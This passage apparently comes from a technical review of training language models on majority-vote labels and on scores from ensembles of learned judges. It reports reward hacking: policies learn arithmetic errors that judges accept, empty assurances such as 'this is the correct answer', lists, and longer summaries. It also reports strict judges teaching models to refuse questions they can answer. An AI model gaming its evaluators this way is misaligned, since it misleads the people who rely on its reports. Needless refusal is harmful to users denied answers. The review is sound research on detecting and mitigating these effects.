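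After training, a single answer from the model was right more often than the majority answer among 64 had been before training. On MATH-500, the method worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers to the same questions. Training on one set of problems also improved accuracy on the others, so the model was not just memorizing its own answers.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model scored 25.9 percent on the easiest of the five MATH-500 difficulty levels, below its 36.3 percent on the middle level. Training raised its score on the easiest level to 71.2 percent and cut the average length of its answers from 2,339 tokens (word fragments) to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may have learned mainly to finish and state an answer. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3 to 39.2 percent.

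Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to five small models and six sets of questions. They reported accuracy at the end of training, not the highest accuracy reached during it. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and question set and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three.

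### Agreement without accuracy

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), an early study in this line of work, Shafayat and colleagues also rewarded answers that matched the majority, and found that models could improve and then collapse. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang read the final scores off a graph and reported that three of the four models achieved 76 to 100 percent of the gain that true answers gave. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, achieved 55 percent.

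The underlying problem is that the reward measures agreement, so a model that gave the same answer to every question would always earn the full reward.

Wang and colleagues separate two causes of a wrong label. The model's most likely answer may itself be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance. For a question with two possible answers, let $B$ be 1 if the most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most likely answer. The label is then wrong with probability

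$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V).$$

If the model is right with probability $\rho > 1/2$ on each of $m$ samples, the probability $V$ that the majority vote is wrong is at most $e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$, which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. More samples reduce errors due to chance, but if the model favours a wrong answer, they make that answer more likely to win. If a model is right 40 percent of the time on such a question, the right answer wins a majority in 21 percent of votes with 15 samples and in only about 5 percent of votes with 63.

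The most complete collapse in this study was that of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Nearly all the voted labels were wrong throughout. The share of samples that agreed with the majority rose towards 100 percent, while accuracy fell to zero from only 0.8 percent before training. The same model's fall from 39.5 to 10.9 percent accuracy on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, is more worrying, although the study doesn't trace that fall to wrong majorities.

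Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, found a similar effect in a model that reads charts. A program drew each chart in eight styles from the same data, so the correct answer was known exactly and didn't depend on the style. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered the same question about each drawing. The researchers then used its most frequent answer as the label and trained the model on it with supervised learning, without reinforcement learning.

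They repeated the experiment five times, with 250 training questions about five kinds of chart and 100 test questions about two other kinds. On the test questions, agreement rose in every run, but the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10.4 to 27.2 percentage points. Accuracy also fell by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the kinds of chart used in training. The effect was unstable. On scatter plots, which the model had often misread from the start, accuracy hardly changed in three runs and fell from between 20 and 32 percent to 6 percent or less in the other two.

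Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos had earlier reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar method that used altered versions of natural images. Khanbayov and Kurban used a different model and combined answers differently, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one. They suggest that the outcome depends on how widely the model's errors are spread.

If the most common wrong answer to a question never accounts for more than $1/L$ of the wrong answers, its share of all answers can't exceed $1/L$ either. Apart from sampling error, any answer with a larger share must therefore be right. For example, if the errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, $L$ is 3 and any answer with a share above one third is right. But $L$ is 1 if every error is the same, and then even a unanimous answer could be wrong.

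In the 7-to-5 example, the answer 18 accounts for seven of the 11 wrong answers, so $L$ is 11/7 and an answer would need more than 64 percent of the votes, but 18 won with 44 percent. On the charts where the majority was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which gives a threshold between 67 and 75 percent. A developer can measure $L$ only on questions with known answers. Training on the majority answer also concentrates the errors, so a threshold that was safe at the start may later become unsafe.

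### Why wrong votes can still help

The 7-to-5 example follows a single question, but a training step usually combines the gradients from many questions. Wilson and colleagues argue that this is why the method works despite so many wrong labels. They measured three models and found that, with 64 or more questions in a batch, less than 1 percent of the change in a model's answers to a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions.

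If 100 wrong labels each push the weights by one unit in unrelated directions, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 10 units, compared with 100 if they all push the same way. The true labels push in a common direction because many questions reward the same good habits. Wrong labels therefore do harm mainly when their errors also share a direction.

Wilson and colleagues express this as a formula. Take a batch of $B$ questions, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have wrong labels. Let $s_g$ be the typical size of a question's gradient with the true label, and $s_e$ the typical size of the error that a wrong label adds at right angles to the true update. Let $\rho_g$ and $\rho_e$ measure how far the true gradients and the errors align from one question to the next (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for the same direction). The misdirected part of the update, relative to the update with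 true labels, has size $R$, where

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

For example, suppose 30 percent of the labels are wrong, errors and true gradients have the same size, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated to one another, the misdirected part is 45 percent as large as the true update with 24 questions in the batch, 22 percent with 256, and 4 percent with 10,000. If the errors are as well aligned with one another as the true gradients are, the misdirected part never falls below 30 percent, however large the batch.

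The formula suggests a test using questions with known answers. A developer computes each question's gradient twice, once with the voted label and once with the true one, and checks whether the differences between the two gradients align across questions more than they would with random rewards. For Qwen3-4B, the alignment of these differences was below 0.001 and no higher than with random rewards, while the true gradients had an alignment of about 0.02 on questions that the majority got right. For all five models studied, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, after a correction for sampling noise.

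The researchers also corrupted the true rewards on purpose and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the update from the true rewards. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they oppose each other. When the researchers reversed a random 20 percent of the rewards, the cosine stayed at 1 within the margin of error. When they reversed the same share by a fixed rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29. When they reversed about 30 percent by that rule, it was slightly negative.

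Wrong majorities can also become right during training. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, Qwen3-4B initially had a wrong majority on 66. After 20 training steps on voted labels from other problems, 13 of the 66, or 19.7 percent, had a right majority. Drawing new samples from the same model corrected 7.3 percent of wrong majorities by chance. With so few problems, the true rate after training could be anywhere from 11 to 29 percent. Three of the 68 majorities that were initially right became wrong.

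Training on true answers still improved accuracy more than training on votes. On all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of single answers by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for training on votes. The difference was larger for the accuracy of a 64-sample majority, which rose by 9.9 points with true answers and 2.6 with votes. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give, on the first try, answers it could already reach by voting. Doubling the batch didn't close the gap. Over nine training steps, the errors also built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

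The labels must also come from the current version of the model. Labels from the original model were almost as accurate (33 percent right, compared with 35 percent), but they produced only 63 percent of the useful part of the update, while labels from the current model produced 98 percent.

This explanation is compatible with the collapses. Wilson and colleagues used each of about 7,000 questions once, in batches of 256. In the failed AIME 2025 run, Wang and colleagues went through the same 30 questions up to 240 times in batches of 24, so the same errors could accumulate. Repetition alone doesn't cause collapse, since Zuo and colleagues trained on the AIME 2024 problems for 80 rounds and got their largest relative gain. The chart model may have failed because it consistently misread whole types of chart, which would give its errors a common direction, but nobody has measured this.

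The evidence for cancellation is also limited, because Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 26 steps. That model belongs to the Qwen family, and earlier research found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. This finding also makes the results of Zuo and colleagues harder to interpret, since their largest gains came from Qwen models.

### Abstaining when the vote is close

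SCRL, a method from Yan and colleagues, adds an acceptance threshold to the vote. The most frequent answer becomes the label only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the votes and leads the second answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the example, 18 has 43.75 percent of the votes but leads by exactly 12.5 points, so SCRL would not reward it. If 18 had won by 8 votes to 5, SCRL would have accepted the wrong label.

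SCRL can still learn from a question without a label. It penalizes an answer that gets less than 12.5 percent of the votes if the model was also at least as uncertain as usual while writing it. In the example, each of the four stray answers has 6.25 percent of the votes and could be penalized. The right answer cannot be penalized because its five votes are 31.25 percent of the total. The reward also depends on the share of votes, so an answer that wins narrowly gets a smaller reward than a unanimous one.

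On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 4.6 percent before training, 16.8 percent after training with the original method, and 26.9 percent after training with SCRL. With twice as many samples per question, SCRL's lead over the original method shrank from 10.1 to 3.8 percentage points (22.8 against 19.0 percent).

The penalties seem to matter more than the threshold. With a smaller model, SCRL reached 8.4 percent on AIME 2025. Removing the threshold reduced this to 3.9 percent, and removing the penalties reduced it to 1.2 percent. On an easier set of problems, removing the threshold made almost no difference.

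The threshold can also reject too much. On Minerva, a set of science problems that need specialized knowledge, the smaller model scored lower with SCRL (29.5 percent) than with the original method (31.6 percent). Yan and colleagues explain that the model's answers were widely scattered, partly because it wrote the same number in different ways. SCRL abstained so often that the model had few positive examples to learn from.

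Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, avoid choosing a single label. Their method treats every answer as a possible label and gives more weight to those with more votes. If the weights were simply proportional to the votes in the example, each sample ending in 18 would receive a push of +0.22, each sample ending in 12 about +0.01, and each of the others −0.40. The wrong answer still gains, but the update no longer suppresses the right one. (The actual method uses a curve to set the weights, so the numbers would differ.)

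If the largest group of matching answers is too small, RESTRAIN treats all the answers as wrong and penalizes every sample, which makes the model more likely to produce different answers. It also makes smaller updates on questions where the original model's answers disagreed, using weights that stay fixed during training so that they don't rise as the model's answers come to agree more.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 mathematics questions and tested it on six other sets. Average accuracy was 38.0 percent before training, 42.2 percent with the original voting method, 51.0 percent with RESTRAIN and 51.4 percent with true answers. Two remedies that Shafayat and colleagues proposed did little better than the original method. Training only on questions with high agreement gave 42.8 percent, and taking all labels from votes before training gave 43.1 percent.

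RESTRAIN nearly matched training on true answers overall only because it did better on two sets of science questions. On the four mathematics sets, it achieved about 80 percent of the gain from training on true answers. The paper's most striking figure, a 140.7 percent improvement on AIME 2025, comes from a second model, whose accuracy was 2.7 percent with the original method and 6.5 percent with RESTRAIN.

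Wang and colleagues keep the voted label but make the update more cautious when the majority is small. Their method also stores a question's answers the first time they are unanimous. If a later vote favours a different answer, the model trains on the stored answers instead. Storing answers raised one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3 to 58.4 percent, but it also preserves unanimous answers that are wrong. The full method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations. On AIME 2025, it still collapsed with both models for which the original method had collapsed.

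These three methods use the number of votes, the model's uncertainty and its earlier answers. All of these come from the same model, so the methods add no outside evidence. They can reject a weak majority, but a model that is consistently and confidently wrong will pass every check.

### Adding evidence to the vote

Tools can supply information that the votes don't contain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the votes in each round. Its method uses tool checks to correct such an answer before it becomes the label.

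In the 7-to-5 example, a program might recompute the result of each solution. Suppose the five samples that end in 12 pass the check, the seven that end in 18 fail, and a sample that passes counts twice. Then 12 wins by 10 to 7, and the update strengthens the right reasoning. The program's result is outside evidence because it doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. But it is only partly independent if the model writes the program. A model that misunderstands the question may write a program that computes the wrong quantity, and the check will then confirm the mistake.

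A committee of different models can also do the voting. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback (RLCCF), in which several language models answer each question repeatedly and vote on a common label. That label supplies the reward for training all of them. A model's votes count for more if its own answers agree with one another. With four open models and four sets of mathematics problems, the models' accuracy rose by an average of about 17 percent relative to its starting level, and the accuracy of their majority vote rose by about 4.5 percent.

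Other models can correct a mistake that only one model makes. Suppose we add two more models to the example, and each answers 12 in eight of its 16 samples and 18 in two. The right answer, 12, then wins the combined vote by 21 to 11. But voting still doesn't check the answer against the facts, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Giving more weight to consistent models is also risky, because agreement among a model's samples can rise while its accuracy falls. Suppose the correct answer is 12. One model answers 18 in all 16 samples, while two others each answer 12 in nine of 16 samples and scatter their remaining answers. A simple count favours 12 by 18 votes to 16. If each model's votes are weighted by the share of its samples that agree, 12 receives 18 × 9/16, or about 10, while 18 keeps its 16. The update then trains all three models towards the wrong answer.

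## Using several learned judges in reinforcement learning

Voting on answers works only when answers can match. Ten good summaries of an article may have no sentence in common, so voting can't select one. For such tasks, developers use a judge's score for each output as the reward. The judge can be a reward model, or a language model that estimates whether a solution is correct. If several judges score each output, the rule for combining their scores serves as an acceptance threshold.

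### How training finds a judge's mistakes

A judge might give nearly every answer a score of 2 but mistakenly give a 4 to one answer in 1,000 that is no better than the rest. Someone who checks 20 answers will probably miss the error. But best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, will almost certainly return an overrated answer if $n$ is 12,500.

Reinforcement learning gets to the same place by changing the weights. To keep the model from changing too much, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If the original model gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the judge gives it the score $r(y)$, the policy that best balances score and penalty is

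$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the overrated answers rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent of the output. With $\beta = 0.2$, they make up 96 percent of it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this formula to calculate how much true reward a faulty judge costs. The judge's error appears in the exponent, divided by $\beta$, so a weak penalty magnifies even small errors.

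Real training runs don't reach this ideal policy, but they can still fail badly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The judge saw each problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, on 200 new problems over 150 training steps.

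| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The accepted mistakes can look ordinary. In one solution, the larger of the two trained models correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the table gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

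Training on the true answers didn't improve the smaller model's accuracy either, so the strongest judge doesn't explain why it stayed flat. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points from true answers but showed no detectable gain with any judge. Within a family, larger judges were harder to fool, but size alone is a poor predictor of how easily a judge is fooled. On Wang's scale, where 0 is a judge's original rate of accepting wrong answers and 1 means accepting all of them, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families ended up with scores from 0.37 to 0.85.

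### Turning several scores into one

Suppose $k$ judges give an answer the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, with average $\bar r$. Three common rules for the combined reward are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \frac{c}{k}\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The third rule subtracts a constant $c$ times the variance of the scores, so it penalizes answers the judges disagree about. For example, three judges might give answer A scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and answer B scores of 4.0, 3.5 and −1.0. The table also includes the median, which some researchers use.

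| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.90 | 2.17 | B |
| Median | 1.90 | 3.50 | B |
| Minimum | 1.80 | −1.00 | A |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 1.90 | 1.66 | A |

The minimum is a graded form of unanimity, because it exceeds a given level only if every judge's score does. Similarly, the median of an odd number of scores corresponds to a majority vote. The combined score only determines how strongly training reinforces an answer compared with the alternatives, so none of these rules blocks anything outright.

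Whether A or B is better depends on why the third judge gave B a low score. B may contain a false claim that the other two judges missed, or the low score may be a mistake. The reason to trust the lowest score is that training favors answers that the judges overrate, so an unusually high score is more suspect than an unusually low one.

Taking the mean of the judges' scores gives only limited protection against this search. The judge in the earlier example overrates one answer in 1,000 by two points. If the developer adds four more judges that each overrate a different one in 1,000 by the same amount, the mean overrates five answers in 1,000, but by only 0.4 points each. With $\beta = 0.2$, these overrated answers make up 3.6 percent of the ideal policy's output, compared with 96 percent for the single judge. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.05, their share rises to 94 percent. Taking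 the minimum score instead keeps their share at 0.5 percent for any $\beta$, because four of the five judges score each of these answers correctly.

The variance penalty can lower an answer's combined reward when one judge raises its score. If three judges each give an answer a 2 and one then raises its score to 6, the combined reward with $c = 0.5$ falls from 2.0 to about 1.6.

The minimum and the median also require scores on a common scale, which reward models don't automatically have. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, and it learns that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ with probability

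$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_2)-r(y_1))}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores in a pair affects a judge's training, so adding 3 to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. But if one judge scores everything three points lower than the others, the minimum will nearly always be that judge's score, and the other judges will have almost no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a training term that pushes the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

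### Testing against a known true reward

Testing whether several judges help requires knowing the true quality of each answer, and asking people about millions of answers is too expensive. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) instead used a method introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which replaces human raters with a reward model. The researchers treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to compare pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, and trained much smaller reward models on those comparisons. Training then used only the small models' scores, while the researchers tracked the gold score to see when the two diverged.

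Each committee had five small reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed a random 25 percent of the comparisons to roughly match how often human raters disagree with one another.

The main tests used reward models with 44 million parameters. With best-of-n sampling, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75 percent when a quarter of the comparisons were wrong. The gold score never started to fall when the minimum or the variance penalty was used, even with 12,500 samples, and it fell with the mean only when a quarter of the comparisons were wrong.

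Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The researchers trained for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline in the gold score but didn't prevent it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a penalty of 0.2, which is 20 times larger and also limited the improvement.

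With noisy comparisons, the variance of the judges' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score, as the policy moved towards answers that only some judges overrated. A variance penalty of 0.1 limited this growth to about 20 percent. Committees of four did noticeably better than committees of three, but a fifth member usually added little. The gains persisted with larger reward models and more training data.

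The test favoured committees in one respect, because random reversals contain no pattern that all the members could learn, while real raters tend to share preferences, such as a liking for longer answers. The experiment also could not detect any fault that the small models inherited from the gold model, since the gold model defined what counted as good.

### Faults that all the judges share

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch on a large body of text, the general first stage called pretraining, with a different random seed for each. They then fine-tuned each model into five reward models, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The five members of a committee could share their pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning, or they could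 differ in pretraining too.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new pairs of answers like those in the training data, but they disagreed much more about the best answers a policy could find. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining also gave the answers that the others ranked highest better scores than models with different pretraining did, so they made many of the same mistakes.

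A model drafted many summaries of each online post, and the largest judges, with 3 billion parameters, chose the best one. A still larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with ones the model wrote without selection. It scored the chosen summaries higher 85.3 percent of the time when a single judge chose, 87.3 percent when a committee with shared pretraining chose, and 90 percent when the committee's members were pretrained with different seeds. The seed affected which part of the text collection each member saw as well as its starting weights, so the extra gain from separate pretraining may come partly from the data.

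The rule for combining the scores mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Coste and colleagues had found that cautious rules did better, perhaps because random label errors made their judges disagree more. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect, with cautious rules doing slightly better when their smaller, less accurate judges scored the summaries.

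In reinforcement learning, the outside judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single judges, often with committees whose members shared pretraining, and least often with more varied committees. The outside judge had learned from the same preferences as the committee, so it may have missed some failures. A general-purpose language model that had not seen those preferences found more failures.

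The researchers then looked for specific faults that survived even in the varied committees, and found five:

- Assistants trained to be helpful wrote lists. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were in list form, whether raters had preferred or rejected them, but after training the share was roughly 50 percent.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied more. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the original text, allowing for gaps, doubled as well.
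- Summaries trained to be factually consistent became very short.
- They also left out numbers, since a summary with fewer details contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, so each judge had learned a real preference. Training then pushed the policy far outside the data, where all the judges extended the same trend. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data, but often agree too readily about cases far from it.

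No rule that sees only the scores can correct such a fault. If every judge adds one point for a list, the mean and the minimum both rise by one point, and the variance doesn't change at all. The mathematics of averaging leads to the same limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on the average of $n$ reward models approaches training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem requires the judges to be independent draws whose errors average out to zero. If they instead share an error $b$, and their individual errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of the average is

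$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $b = \sigma = 1$, this is 2 for one judge, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred.

### Mixing the worst case with the best guess

The minimum can be too cautious, since a single harsh judge can hold back a good answer. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, mix it with a best guess. In simplified form, their reward is

$$R = w\,\hat r + (1-w)\min_i r_i,$$

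where $\hat r$ is the score from the judge that is most certain of its own estimate, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the first judge is the most certain in the earlier example, $w = 0.6$ gives 1.92 for answer A and 2.0 for answer B. With $w = 0.4$, the scores are 1.88 and 1.0, and A wins.

Their five judges were five output layers, or heads, on one shared Llama-3-8B model. Each head gave an average score and a standard deviation as its estimate of uncertainty. The researchers trained a chat model for 800 steps and tested it on general benchmarks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and factual knowledge. With $w = 0.4$ and $w = 0.6$, average accuracy was 2.4 and 2.0 percent higher than with the best guess alone. After 200 steps, the differences had been 1.0 and 1.4 percent. On some tests, such as school mathematics, the model trained on the best guess alone got worse between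 steps 200 and 800.

In a separate comparison, training on the minimum of the five scores beat training on the maximum on 12 of 16 tests. Training on the mean gave results between the two and tended to make the model worse late in training. Yan and colleagues suggest that rejecting a good answer does little harm because most prompts have other good answers for the model to find, but rewarding a bad one can lead training in the wrong direction.

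Some of the gain from using the minimum of several scores may come from weaker training rather than better judgement. In a further experiment, random numbers replaced the scores, which should teach the model nothing useful. Its performance declined most with a single random score, less with the minimum of several, and least with a constant score, which is the same for every answer. The minimum varies less from answer to answer than a single score does, so it changes the model less. An algorithm such as GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, would probably undo much of this effect.

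Heads on a shared model take much less compute than separate judges. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three heads on one model with three full reward models, again using a larger model as the gold reward, and found similar gold scores. But heads share all their pretraining, and the Google experiments suggest that much of the useful variety comes from differences in pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that in an earlier comparison, judges with their own small add-on modules inside the shared model resisted exploitation better than judges that differed only in their heads. Other researchers average the weights of several reward models into one. This takes even less compute to run, but the merged model gives a single score, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

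### Committees of current language models

More recent experiments use general language models as judges, often from different companies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, raising accuracy from about 30 to over 90 percent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

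In that experiment, the model judged its own work. The researchers then added three fixed judges from other developers (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo) and averaged the four logarithms. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

An average of logarithms penalizes a single low probability more than an ordinary average does. If three judges give a solution a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. One very low probability would therefore have lowered the reward a great deal. The failure suggests that such low probabilities became rare, although the researchers didn't test the minimum itself.

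Giving the judge correct answers to a small share of the training questions helped far more than adding the three extra judges. When the judge saw the correct answer for 10 percent of the questions, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With only 1 percent, it declined slightly. Empty assurances presumably stop working when the judge can compare the solution with the correct answer, and the model can't tell which questions those will be.

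*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that varied judges can still share errors in the outputs a policy learns to produce during training. A developer who measures how often judges disagree before training may therefore overestimate how well those judges will protect against the trained policy.

Shared errors can also make a model reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for declining to answer. The judges at their normal setting accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer every question. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter.

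Training with a strict judge then made a Llama model stop naming the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia or the Roman Empire. Before training, the model could name 187 such capitals that were not among the training questions. Afterwards it declined to name 98 percent of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 percent of those it had refused, so the training had not erased the answers. Of the 750 training questions, only 12 were about former states and had a correct answer from the model. The judge had rejected 11 of those answers, which caused the later refusals.

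To confirm this, the researchers set the verdicts on the 12 answers by hand and left the others unchanged. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the true answer key, the model refused 5 percent of the other former capitals when all 12 verdicts were favourable and 90 percent when all were unfavourable.

A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem. At the same level of strictness, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two trained models then refused to answer about 85 and 95 percent of the former capitals they knew. Although the judges came from different laboratories, they tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time.

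Mistakes without a pattern did much less harm. In one test, the grader accepted 35 percent of wrong answers, chosen by a formula unrelated to their content. The model learned those wrong answers, so the grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of its mistakes on the training questions. On new questions, the rate was 35 to 36 percent, about what chance would give. This fits the finding that wrong majority labels do lasting damage mainly when their errors share a pattern.

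The result also limits the argument that rejecting good answers is harmless. If a judge rejects one good summary, the model can write another, but a question about the capital of Yugoslavia has only one right answer. And if the judges reject good answers to a whole category of questions, the model will stop attempting those questions. Overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal in these experiments, so Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections separately for each kind of question before training begins. The models and judges in all these studies are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, apart from one strong judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. That judge didn't create the blind spot, and no committee in the study included it.

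### Voting on a policy inside learned simulators

The committees described so far score single outputs, but in an older method from robotics, a committee votes on the policy itself. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) presented this method, ME-TRPO, to help robots learn to move with little practice in the real environment. It trains neural networks to predict how the robot's position and speed will change after each action. The policy can then practise using each network as a simulator, without risk to the robot.

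A learned simulator is a kind of judge, and a policy can exploit its errors too. If the simulator's training data didn't include a certain movement, it may wrongly predict that the movement will make the robot go forward very fast. When a policy for a simple swimming robot was trained with a single simulator, its predicted performance rose during training while its real performance fell.

ME-TRPO uses several simulators and repeats these steps:

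1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record what happens, usually for 3,000 time steps.
2. Train all the simulators on all the data so far. They differ only in their starting weights and in the order in which they see the data.
3. Improve the policy with simulated practice. At every time step, a randomly chosen simulator predicts what happens next, so the policy can't rely on the errors of any one of them.
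4. After every five updates, test the new policy and the old one in each simulator.
5. Continue while more than 70 percent of the simulators report an improvement. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, stop and return to step 1.

If $\hat\eta_k(\theta)$ is the performance that simulator $k$ predicts for a policy with weights $\theta$, the share of votes in favour is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\eta_k(\theta_{\text{new}}) > \hat\eta_k(\theta_{\text{old}})\big],$$

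where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise. Each simulator has one vote, so a simulator that predicts an absurdly large gain can't outweigh the others, as it could with an average.

With five simulators, the threshold means the new policy must outperform the old one in at least four. If it were no better and each simulator's result were an independent coin toss, this would still happen 19 percent of the time. With 20 simulators, it would have to outperform the old one in at least 15, which would happen only 2 percent of the time. The actual results are not independent, because all the simulators learn from the same data.

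The requirement is also looser than a vote on every update, because five updates take effect before each vote and training can continue through several failed votes in case the policy recovers. The votes mainly determine when the simulated practice ends and the policy returns to the real environment.

Kurutach and colleagues tested the method on six simulated bodies: a swimmer, a snake, a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant", a two-legged "half cheetah" and a humanoid. The "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, MuJoCo. They report that ME-TRPO performed as well as the leading methods that don't use learned simulators, with about a hundredth of the data from MuJoCo.

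Performance kept improving as the number of simulators rose from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, especially for the half cheetah and the ant, whose movements are harder to predict. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because the extra simulators also made the practice more varied. In a separate test with 5 simulators, the researchers changed only the rule for when to stop practising. Stopping by vote worked well across the different bodies, while stopping after a fixed number of updates could work only if the researchers chose the right number.

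Using the mean or median of the simulators' predictions at each step let the policy exploit their errors, and performance on the half cheetah task declined late in training. Picking one simulator at random at each step was more reliable because it exposed the policy to the simulators' disagreements, which the mean and median hide.

Unlike a fixed set of reward models, ME-TRPO can correct an error that all its simulators share. When a policy exploits the error, the next run in the real environment reveals it, and the simulators are trained on the new data. Most of the reward models described above received no new human judgements during training, and Coste and colleagues left open whether their results would hold if the models did.

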